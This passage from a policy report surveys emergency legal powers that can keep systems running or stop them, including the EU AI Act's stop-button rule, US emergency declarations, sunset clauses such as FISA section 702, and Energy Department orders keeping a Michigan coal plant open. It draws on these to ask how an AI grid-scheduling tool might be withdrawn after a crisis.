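In an emergency, Article 46 lets the authority permit a system before anyone has finished proving that it meets the Act's substantive requirements. The authority must still conclude that the system meets those requirements, which include human oversight and the ability to stop it. The authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission can find the permission unjustified. Neither American waiver receives as much outside review.

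Article 46 makes it easier to bring in a new system during a crisis, but it does not authorise anyone to keep an old one that has failed its checks. An operator could come to depend on the new system while it is still being assessed. If the system then failed the assessment, the operator would have to remove it, possibly without a fallback, and Article 46 would provide no legal ground for delay.

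A broader exclusion, in Article 2(3), applies even without an emergency. It puts AI systems outside the Act when they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A scheduling tool that serves only an army base could be exempt, but if it also serves the neighbouring town, the Act covers that civilian use. Any power to stop an exempt system has to come from national law or the chain of command.

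### Rules that compel continued service

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president some of the broadest powers over private companies. Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept and perform contracts that are necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, and to put them ahead of other work. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. "National defence" includes emergency preparedness and the protection or restoration of critical infrastructure, so a power grid could qualify. The president does not have to declare an emergency to use these powers. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000. The Act protects companies that comply from liability for damages.

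If a supplier planned to retire the model behind a grid operator's scheduling tool during a winter of blackouts, the government might use Title I to make the supplier keep it running. But the grid operator might lose the tool in the same emergency if the government ordered the cloud company that hosts it to put military work first.

It is less clear whether an order could make a supplier change its model or drop its usual conditions. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale or payment. A supplier could argue that its limits on use are among those terms, though a court might disagree. Courts can review orders under the Act, but a phrase as broad as "necessary or appropriate" gives them little basis for judging an order.

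The Act also contains a sunset clause, under which most of Title I and several other parts of the Act expire unless Congress extends them. An extension passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025, so any later order under Title I needs a further extension that was in force when the government issued the order. Congress has renewed the Act many times since 1950, so the clause has mostly made Congress reconsider these powers from time to time.

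Other laws compel service in particular industries. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for instance, lets the energy secretary order a power plant to keep running in an emergency.

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to compel communications service or end it. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president can have the government take over any facility for wire communication, or close it and remove its equipment. The president has similar powers over radio stations in a wider range of emergencies, including a public disaster. The owners are entitled to just compensation.

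Congress wrote these provisions for telephones, telegraphs and radio. The Act's definition of wire communication includes supporting facilities and services, so a president might claim that it covers the network links to a data centre, or even the data centre itself. An operator whose business was computing rather than communication would have a good argument against that. A president could more plausibly use the Act to cut an AI system's connections than to order someone to switch off the model, and cutting the connections might not affect a copy running inside a control room.

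The power over wire facilities expires six months after the war or threat of war ends, or earlier if both houses of Congress pass a concurrent resolution. The president does not sign such resolutions, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot use procedures like this to bypass the president's veto. To end the power early, Congress would probably need to pass an ordinary bill, and would then face the retrieval problem that Justice Gorsuch described.

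### Rules that permit or require a stop

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. Companies must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, override its output, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the regulator if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk.

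Most of these rules do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. The main duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and medical devices. A European grid operator's AI tool may well have a stop button today, but Article 14 does not yet require one.

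Even when it applies, Article 14 will regulate the AI system more than the service that depends on it. A scheduling tool can halt in a safe state and still leave the engineers without a schedule, and the article does not require the operator to keep a manual method of scheduling. The article may not cover such a tool at all, because the Act's high-risk category for electricity supply is limited to "safety components", and a tool that mainly plans output might not be one.

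Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, includes rules for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. An early version of the bill would have required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control of a facility and return the facility to human control. The final law requires them only to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of recognised guidance such as NIST's framework. That policy could include a shutdown plan, but the law does not explicitly require one.

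The same law makes it harder for the state to order a stop. Any government restriction on the lawful private use of computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. An order to stop a tool that was about to cause a blackout would probably meet that test. A regulator who suspected that a tool was slowly becoming less accurate might find it harder to satisfy a court, especially before anything had gone wrong.

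An AI system can be stopped under laws that have little to do with AI safety, such as export controls. The US government used export controls in a June 2026 letter that led to a sudden withdrawal.

The table sorts the main provisions by what they allow.

| Provision | Effect | Who decides | Test | How long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 exception | Suspends a rule | Agency head | Necessary for national security | Up to one year | Report to two presidential advisers |
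| M-25-21 waiver | Suspends a rule | Agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed end | Yearly reassessment; report to the budget office |
| AI Act, Article 46 | Suspends a rule | National market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, such as public security | Limited period during the assessment | Other member states and the Commission |
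| NSPM-11 ban on suppliers' switches | Compels service | Federal government; no official named | None stated for approving a shutdown | Indefinite | None stated |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Compels service | President or a delegate | Necessary or appropriate for national defence | Depends on the order and on Congress extending Title I | Courts, within broad limits |
| Communications Act, section 606 (wire) | Compels service or permits a stop | President | Proclaimed war or threat of war, and a national security need | Until six months after the war or threat | Congress, probably only by passing a bill |
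| M-25-21 duty to discontinue | Requires a stop | Agency | System fails the minimum practices | Until it complies | Budget office |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Permits a stop | Person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | Any time, once the duty applies | None before the stop |
| Montana, limits on state action | Permits a stop | State or local government | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Not stated | Courts |

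Most provisions for keeping a system running leave the decision to a president, an agency head or another senior official. Under Article 14, the person who can stop a system may be an engineer on the night shift. This suits a sudden malfunction, because the engineer can act within seconds. But the senior official will usually have more authority to keep the system running than the engineer has to keep it off.

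None of the provisions in the table requires an operator to prove, before an emergency begins, that it can work without its AI system. An official with full legal power to order a shutdown might therefore still hesitate to use it.

Legal texts also cannot show how often officials use these powers. NSPM-11 does not require agencies to publish their exceptions, and the contract clauses governing what a supplier can do are often confidential. An agency head might never grant an exception, or might grant a new one every year. An operator might also keep a system running through a crisis because an official asked by phone, without anyone invoking a law.

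## Historical data: how often emergency powers end

Governments usually present emergency powers as temporary. The longest record of whether these powers end comes from the United States, where Congress tried in 1976 to stop emergencies from staying in force for decades after the danger had passed.

### The National Emergencies Act

The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the bank crisis of 1933, Harry Truman another during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon the other two. Congress ended all four in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and set rules for new ones. A president who declares an emergency must name the laws whose powers the government will use, and the declaration lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

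The Act does not define an emergency. It also does not require a president to make any specific findings (Kranz, 2026, *One year of Trump’s “Energy Emergency” in Context and in Court*). A declaration unlocks powers in 137 provisions of other laws, on subjects from agriculture to military deployment, according to the count in Goitein (2025), *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*.

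The Act originally let Congress end any emergency with a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes this as the Act's primary check on the president. The Supreme Court ended it in 1983 by ruling against such procedures in *INS v. Chadha*. Congress later amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so ending an emergency against a president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both chambers. Justice Gorsuch called this "a one-way ratchet". Emergencies still expire after a year unless they are renewed, but the president alone decides whether to renew them.

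### Ninety-one declarations

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and 24 June 2026. About 47 were still in force at the end of that period, up from 31 in February 2019. The figure of 47 is approximate because the status of six entries is unclear. A newsletter article, The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, gives 48. Of the emergencies still in force, the oldest, which concerns Iranian government property, was 46 years old. Twenty-four had lasted more than ten years, and the median age was about eleven.

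Of the 30 emergencies on the same list that were in force in June 2016, 24 were still in force ten years later. Presidents therefore renewed roughly 98 percent of emergencies each year and let about 2 percent end. Even 2 percent may be an overstatement, because some of the emergencies that ended overlapped with others that continued. When President Trump revoked a 1995 emergency about terrorism in the Middle East, a broader one on terrorism stayed in force, and when he revoked a 2004 emergency on Syria, a second Syrian emergency remained.

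Of the 38 declarations that had clearly ended by June 2026, presidents revoked 32 and let five expire, and Congress ended one. In some cases a new emergency replaced the old one, as happened with export controls.

These figures are weaker evidence for a ratchet than they look, because most of the emergencies in force were declared to impose economic sanctions. Under a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president must declare an emergency to freeze a foreign government's assets and must renew it to keep them frozen. Goitein explains that presidents have treated this law as a general sanctions power. The annual renewal of sanctions on North Korea shows that American policy towards the country has not changed much, which is not evidence that a crisis measure has outlived its crisis.

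The few emergencies that did not rely on the sanctions law are a better test. Goitein counts five before 2019 and describes them all as responses to sudden events. President George W. Bush revoked the one for Hurricane Katrina after eight weeks, and the one for the 2009 influenza pandemic was never renewed. But the emergency declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in force, as is one from 1996 on the movement of ships near Cuba. A plausible explanation is that the storm and the pandemic had visible ends, while terrorism and a hostile neighbour do not. This explanation rests on very few cases.

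### Has Congress ever ended one?

*Manufactured Emergencies* (2020), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, observed that Congress had never used the Act to reverse a president's declaration. That remained true until 10 April 2023, when a joint resolution ended the national emergency on COVID-19.

In this exception, Congress ended the emergency only a month early. President Biden opposed the resolution but signed it, and his administration had already planned to end the emergency on 11 May. In 2019, both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him. Congress has never ended an emergency over a president's veto.

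The COVID-19 emergency also illustrates Higgs's point that officials find new purposes for old programmes. In 2022 the Biden administration relied on the emergency to try to cancel more than $400 billion in student debt, but the Supreme Court later blocked the plan.

### An emergency with no natural end

On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency. In the declaration, he blamed high prices on inadequate supply and predicted that demand from "the next generation of technology" would make the shortage much worse. Christine Wallace, a company executive who supports the declaration, wrote in *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that it "isn't tied to a specific event and has no natural time limit". She sees this as an advantage because agencies can keep using the powers until the president decides otherwise.

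Critics doubt that there was an emergency. Goitein notes that the United States is the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas. Diamond argues that an administration worried about supply would not be trying to block wind power, which the declaration leaves out of its definition of energy. Supporters could reply that wind does not provide power on demand, but this would not explain why the declaration also excludes electricity storage.

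Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation, according to Diamond, and expanded it several times that spring. Officials have cited the emergency when ordering power plants to stay open past their retirement dates. It also allows the president to waive the Defense Production Act's limits on how he can direct investment in domestic industry. The waiver requires only a declared national emergency, so it can last as long as the president keeps renewing the emergency.

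A hurricane emergency becomes harder to justify once the water has gone down. No comparable event would show that the energy emergency was over, particularly if data centres' demand for electricity keeps growing. An emergency waiver for an AI system could also lack a clear end point if the official who granted it cited a general condition such as "growing cyber threats" instead of a particular attack.

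### Comparisons between countries

American emergencies are unusual in that so many of them are sanctions, which makes comparisons with other countries useful. *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one.

The association is strong, but it does not show that emergencies cause the erosion. A war or insurgency can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency, and a leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare one as a first step. Democratic decline is uncommon in any single year, so most states of emergency probably pass without it even if the risk is 75 percent higher.

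About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether these provisions help governments cope with natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected the result on deaths, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. However, countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier.

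Evidence from the pandemic is more encouraging. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed national responses to COVID-19 and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often constrained national leaders. For example, judges insisted on proper procedure and struck down measures they considered disproportionate. Many governments relied on ordinary public health laws and never declared a constitutional state of emergency. Ginsburg and Versteeg were partly answering Posner and Vermeule, who argue that courts and legislatures can do little to restrain a government in a crisis.

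*Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, covered 144 countries and recorded violations of democratic standards, such as restrictions on the media and discriminatory measures. Countries with more violations did not have fewer deaths. This is evidence against the idea that governments had to break these standards to save lives, although the quality of official death counts varied widely between countries.

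These studies measure how governments behave during an emergency and what happens to rights and democracy, but not how often a power outlasts the crisis that justified it. A court can strike down a curfew without affecting whether the government still has its emergency powers two years later. The history of laws with expiry dates is more direct evidence of how often such powers end.

### The record of sunset clauses

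When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiration date. Congress extended those two several times, along with a related power from 2004. All three lapsed briefly in June 2015 and expired in March 2020. The House and Senate then failed to agree on a renewal.

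One of the expired provisions had been the legal basis for the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Congress replaced the bulk programme with a narrower one in 2015, and the agency shut that down in 2019 after technical problems, so it had little to lose when the provision expired. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2020 that the narrower programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

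Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been much harder to give up. It let intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702.

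In April 2026 the House rejected a five-year renewal of section 702, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead (Nextgov, *Senate passes 10-day FISA extension after House revolt sinks long-term deal*, 2026). Congress then passed a six-week extension, which the House approved 261 to 111 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension before a recess, and section 702 expired the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had expected this to be the first meaningful lapse since the law's creation.

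The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. Companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

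Congress may restore the power before then. Three senior officials asked it to do so in November, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The matter was still unsettled on 18 November. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This legal fallback could hardly handle the same volume, since the government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. In June, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to look for other methods of collection and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

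Even when lawmakers renew a power, its expiry date gives them a chance to change the terms. When Congress renewed section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal rules for searching section 702 data for Americans' communications. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI already had such rules before Congress acted, so the law may explain only part of the drop.

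The UK's Coronavirus Act came much closer to ending on time. Parliament passed it in March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its temporary provisions and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. The government's plan *Living with COVID-19* (February 2022) counted 40 temporary provisions in areas the UK government controls. Ministers had ended 20 of them early, and another 16 were about to expire on schedule. The government kept the last four for up to six more months. Some of these allowed courts to hold hearings by video link, and Parliament then made that power permanent in another law.

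This record makes British emergency powers look more temporary than they were. Most of England's lockdown rules relied on a 1984 public health law with no expiry date, so the Coronavirus Act could lapse without removing the government's main power to impose a lockdown.

A state of emergency can end while versions of its powers remain in law. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times before it ended in November 2017. By then a new law had moved versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including house searches and limits on where suspects could go. Parliament made these permanent in 2021.

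| Power | Who must agree to keep it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | The president alone | About 98 percent renewed each year from 2016 to 2026 |
| PATRIOT Act, 16 surveillance provisions | Congress and the president | 14 made permanent in 2006; two expired in 2020 |
| FISA section 702 | Congress and the president | Renewed repeatedly; expired in June 2026, but collection continues |
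| UK Coronavirus Act, 40 temporary provisions | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | 20 ended early, 16 on time; four kept for up to six more months |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | Parliament | Extended six times; ended in 2017, with several powers moved into ordinary law |

### Why some powers ended

Emergency powers seem more likely to end when they are harder to renew. An American president can renew a national emergency with a signature and almost always does. Renewing Section 702 required a majority in both chambers of Congress, and in 2026 a dispute over whether to require warrants for searches of Americans' data blocked it. But the difficulty of renewal cannot be the whole explanation, because the British government had a large majority in 2022 and could probably have kept more of the Coronavirus Act if it had wanted to.

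The British case fits better with the pattern in the American list, where emergency powers were more likely to end when the crisis had a visible end. By early 2022 most British adults had received a vaccine, and members of the governing party openly opposed further restrictions. Terrorism has no comparable end point, and the French and American powers against it have mostly lasted, either as emergency measures or as ordinary law.

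Governments also seem more likely to keep powers they depend on. The phone-records power expired after the agency had stopped using it, while officials are fighting to restore section 702, which supplies much of the president's daily briefing. In Britain, the courts had come to use video hearings routinely, and Parliament kept them. These outcomes fit crisis dependence, but governments may just have kept what worked. The legal record rarely shows which explanation is right, because it contains little about how well an agency could have managed without the power.

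All these comparisons involve a handful of well-known laws, which attract attention partly because people fought over them. Minor emergency rules that expired quietly are missing, and including them would probably make emergency powers look more temporary.

### From laws to machines

A power and the technical system that uses it can end at different times. The National Security Agency switched off its phone-records programme months before the legal authority expired, and the section 702 system kept running after Congress let the law lapse. If an emergency waiver for a grid operator's AI scheduling tool expired, the engineers might keep using the tool under a different rule.

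The 98 percent renewal rate is also a poor guide to how often organisations would keep an AI system after a crisis. Switching costs could make an AI system harder to end than a legal power. But a president can renew an emergency with almost no effort, while an AI system costs money to run and competes with newer products, which gives its owner reasons to drop it.

Because existing orders under section 702 stayed valid, the agencies could keep collecting for nine months after the law ended. They could use that time to prepare to work under individual court orders or to lobby for the old power to return. An operator given a similar grace period before withdrawing an AI tool would face the same choice.

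## Power plants kept open or closed in emergencies

Power plants resemble AI systems more closely than surveillance laws do. People depend on a plant's output, running it costs money, and the owner usually announces its closure years ahead. Since May 2025, the US Energy Department has used an emergency law to block several closures shortly before they were due. These cases show how an emergency affected planned withdrawals.

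### Section 202(c) and its 90-day limit

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or transmit electricity during a war or an emergency. The secretary decides whether an emergency exists. The law lists causes including a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or power plants, and "other causes". The secretary can act without a presidential declaration, although recent orders also cite the national energy emergency of 2025.

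Some orders conflict with environmental rules, for example by making a plant run for more hours than its permit allows. In 2015, Congress let such orders override those rules but required them to expire within 90 days. The secretary can renew them, as Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* explains, and the law sets no maximum number of renewals.

Secretaries rarely used to invoke the section. POWER (2026), a trade magazine, cites a congressional count of 20 events that led to orders between 2000 and June 2025, 11 of them related to weather. It also counted 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and the start of April 2026.

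### Seven orders for one coal plant

J.H. Campbell is a 1,420-megawatt coal plant in Michigan. In 2021 its owner, Consumers Energy, announced plans to close it 15 years early, and later set the date at 31 May 2025. The plan came out of a settlement with the state's attorney general, regulatory staff and environmental groups, according to *The DOE's Generator Retirement Policy Needs Guardrails*, a critique of the DOE's orders by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. MISO, which operates the grid across 15 states, approved the closure in March 2022. Consumers Energy bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant to replace part of Campbell's output, and in early May 2025 MISO concluded that the region would have enough generation for the summer.

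Eight days before the closing date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available. Consumers Energy had to restock its coal at short notice. Wright has renewed the order every time it was about to expire.

| Order | Issued | In force until |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23 May 2025 | 21 August 2025 |
| Second | 20 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Third | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
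| Fourth | 17 February 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
| Fifth | 18 May 2026 | 16 August 2026 |
| Sixth | 14 August 2026 | 14 November 2026 |
| Seventh | 13 November 2026 | 12 February 2027 |

The stated reasons changed. The first order relied on a forecast from NERC, which assesses the reliability of the North American grid, that the region could run short of electricity in the summer of 2025, most likely in August. By November the Department of Energy was describing a year-round shortage. The seventh order cites winter storms (Dwyer, 2026, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*). In the sixth order, *Order No. 202-26-39* (Department of Energy, 2026), Wright wrote that the emergency was likely to continue "in subsequent years" and that a faster process for connecting new plants would probably add no capacity for the next few years. On that reasoning, the 90-day limit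 has little effect on when the plant closes and mainly sets how often the secretary renews the order.

The department has treated other plants the same way. In April 2026, according to POWER, its orders were keeping about 4.4 gigawatts of capacity open at six plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana and Colorado. Together, that log and the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) list 29 orders for the six plants by mid-November. Twenty-three of those orders had expired, and the department issued a new one each time. In June it also began issuing 90-day orders for a unit in Orlando, Florida.

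### What the plants cost and how much they ran

Estimates of Campbell's cost vary widely. R Street reports that Consumers Energy spent $254 million running the plant under the orders and earned $119 million by selling the electricity, for a net cost of $135 million. Canary Media reports that at a court hearing in May 2026, the company's lawyer put the net cost so far at $43 million. In November the company said it had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). Environmental groups put the cost to Midwestern families at more than $600,000 a day. Some of these figures subtract the plant's earnings and others may not. They also cover different periods, and a cold month with high electricity prices can reduce the net cost considerably.

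Electricity customers across MISO's northern and central areas now share the difference. Consumers Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, to let it recover the cost from the wider region, and FERC granted the request in its *Order on Complaint* (2025). R Street notes that Consumers Energy would have borne the full cost if it had chosen to keep the plant open itself. It worries that owners elsewhere could announce closures they do not intend, hoping the government will order the plants to stay open and guarantee their costs.

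This is a more extreme version of the case in the 30-month example where the operator bears only half the monthly loss. The secretary decides whether to renew and pays nothing from the department's budget, while the owner expects to get its money back, so neither has a strong financial reason to end the arrangement.

Campbell generated about 1.43 million megawatt-hours between January and May 2026, roughly 28 percent of what it could have produced at full power. Two of the six plants produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026, and another was offline for repairs by June, according to Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*. A valve at Colorado's Craig unit had broken 11 days before the department ordered the unit to stay available, and it could not run until 20 January.

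Customers owe money even for an idle plant. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects TransAlta 202(c) cost-recovery plan for Centralia unit*, reports that FERC decided utilities in the Northwest must pay nearly $20 million for a single 90-day order covering the Centralia unit in Washington state, even though the unit produced no electricity. An idle plant can still be valuable as insurance, but a broken plant provides no insurance until someone repairs it.

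### The case for the orders

The department's strongest evidence comes from Winter Storm Fern, which hit much of the country in late January 2026. MISO declared an emergency on 24 January because of high demand and breakdowns at other plants. Campbell produced more than 650 megawatts every day from 21 January to 1 February, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prevents Closure of Coal Plant That Provided Essential Power* (2026). In the same document, Wright said that keeping coal plants open had probably saved hundreds of American lives.

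NERC considers the MISO region at high risk of shortfalls over the next five years, because data centres are increasing demand while older plants close. A survey by MISO and state regulators projected a deficit of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, growing to 8.2 gigawatts by 2030.

Wright also argues that closing a coal plant is hard to undo. In the sixth order, he wrote that workers, contracts and permits could delay a restart, and that dismantling the plant would make these problems much worse. This is Dixit and Pindyck's argument for waiting to learn more, but the orders do not describe any finding that would allow Campbell to close.

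R Street sees a possible justification for the orders. Each grid operator plans for its own worst case and may underestimate the danger of several regions running short at once, as they nearly did during Fern. Keeping old plants open would then insure against a rare disaster. But R Street objects that nobody compared the cost of doing so with the cost of alternatives, such as paying large customers to use less power or mothballing the plants and recalling them later. It also points out that a plant can run during a storm without being needed. To show that Campbell prevented a blackout, the department would need to estimate what would have happened without the plant, and its public statements include no such estimate.

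### Who objected

Michigan, Illinois and Minnesota challenged the first Campbell order in court, and Michigan's attorney general, Nessel, later asked the department to reconsider the fifth. Washington state, which passed a law in 2011 to phase out coal power by 2025, went to court over Centralia. The Centralia order prolongs the dependence it is supposed to manage, because it delays the owner's plan to replace coal by converting the unit to natural gas.

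The grid operators had approved the closures and, according to R Street, did not request the orders. But PJM, which operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic, publicly supported the order for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania because it was worried about demand outpacing supply. PJM's own review had found no reliability problem with closing Eddystone, which had run less than 1 percent of the time over the previous four years. That finding is compatible with PJM's support for the order, since such reviews mostly check whether a closure would overload particular power lines and do not always assess whether the region has enough generation.

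Plant owners also responded differently to the orders. Two of the five owners of the Craig unit asked the department to reconsider, arguing that the order was unwarranted. Consumers Energy took part in the Campbell case mainly to protect its right to recover costs.

### The court ruling and the seventh order

The administration told the judges that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, according to Inside Climate News. On 11 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 3–0 against it, Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) report in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*. The court's opinion, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), limits section 202(c) in two ways. The department must identify a risk of substantial harm from a shortage that calls for immediate action. It must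 also show that the action needs to be taken by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states", because Congress left long-term planning of power plants to the states.

Campbell stayed open despite the ruling. The department asked the full court to rehear the case and issued the seventh order on 13 November, before the court had decided whether to rehear it. Daly (2026), in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*, described the new order as defiance of the ruling, and environmental groups called it illegal. The dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

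The delay would have been a problem even if the department had accepted the ruling at once. The judges ruled nearly 16 months after the first order, which lasted 90 days and had expired more than a year earlier. Challenges to the other plants' orders were on hold in the meantime. A ruling that late can clarify the law for future orders, but it cannot restore the closing date that the first order overrode.

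### The same law during a storm

The department issued another 20 orders under section 202(c) for Winter Storm Fern, and all of them ended within three weeks. Grid operators and utilities had applied for them. Some allowed power plants to exceed their pollution limits, and others let operators call on backup generators at data centres as a last resort. The department extended several orders by a few days when the cold persisted. The last, for New England, expired on 14 February.

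The same officials issued both sets of orders under the same law in the same winter, so neither the law's wording nor the administration's character can explain why only one set ended. The department issued the storm orders on request, for an event with an obvious end. Operators also had little reason to want more time, since running plants beyond their permits is useful in a cold snap but mostly unnecessary afterwards. The Campbell orders rest on a forecast shortage that could last for years, and the department issued them to prevent a closure it opposed.

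### Germany's extra three and a half months

Germany extended the closing date for its last nuclear reactors once, then kept to it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament set closing dates for every reactor, and the last three were due to close by 31 December 2022. Russia then invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries to Germany. The three reactors supplied about 6 percent of the country's electricity. Within the governing coalition, the Greens wanted to keep two in reserve for the winter, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run for longer.

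Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute in October 2022, and parliament amended the law the next month. The amendment let all three reactors run until 15 April 2023 at the latest, using only the fuel they already had. They closed on that day, although the Free Democrats and the opposition Christian Democrats wanted to keep them running.

The ban on new fuel made the date more credible. The reactors' output was already declining as their fuel ran down, and ordering more would have taken many months, so if the government had changed its mind in March, signing another extension would not have been enough. It would also have needed a new law, which the Greens could have blocked. The emergency had also eased by April. The winter had been mild, gas stores were unusually full for the season, and new terminals were importing gas by ship. Germany had also brought coal plants back into service under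 a separate law that expired in March 2024.

Germany shows that a government can keep to an exit date after an emergency extension, but doing so was not necessarily good policy. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, 2019) estimates that the earlier closures cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors.

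### California's extra five years

Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, supplies nearly a tenth of the state's electricity. In 2016 its owner, PG&E, agreed with environmental groups and unions to close its two reactors in 2024 and 2025. In August 2020 a heatwave caused rolling blackouts, and officials feared worse ones after the plant closed. In September 2022, during another heatwave, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that postponed the closures to October 2029 and October 2030 and offered PG&E a loan of up to $1.4 billion.

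The law allowed the state's utilities regulator to restore the earlier closure dates if the extension proved too expensive or if enough clean replacement power was already running, but the regulator approved the extension in December 2023. California has since built batteries quickly, with more than 13 gigawatts installed by the end of 2024, about six times the capacity of Diablo Canyon. However, batteries only store electricity, and most of these can run at full power for only about four hours.

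PG&E applied in 2023 for federal licences that would let the Diablo Canyon reactors run for another 20 years. It did not have to limit its request to the five years the state had allowed, and a federal licence would not by itself override the state's closure dates. But a plant licensed into the 2040s would be an obvious candidate for another extension if California faced a power shortage in 2029.

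### Japan's shutdown

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The country's 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, and by May 2012 all of them were off.

Japan's reactors shut down separately rather than under a single order. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked one company to stop its Hamaoka plant, which stands in an earthquake zone, and the company agreed although Kan had no clear legal power to compel it. Most of the others stopped for routine inspections, which Japanese law required about every 13 months, and then did not restart. Restarting a reactor required the consent of local leaders by custom, and later also the approval of a new safety regulator. Reactors now stayed off unless several parties agreed to restart them, whereas one official can keep the Campbell plant open by signing an order.

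Dependence on nuclear power did create pressure to restart reactors. The government feared blackouts around Osaka and restarted two reactors in July 2012, but these stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power for almost two years. It managed by importing gas, oil and coal and by using less electricity. The economy ministry estimated the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen in the 2013 financial year. In the summer of 2011, the government had ordered large customers in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their peak use by 15 percent.

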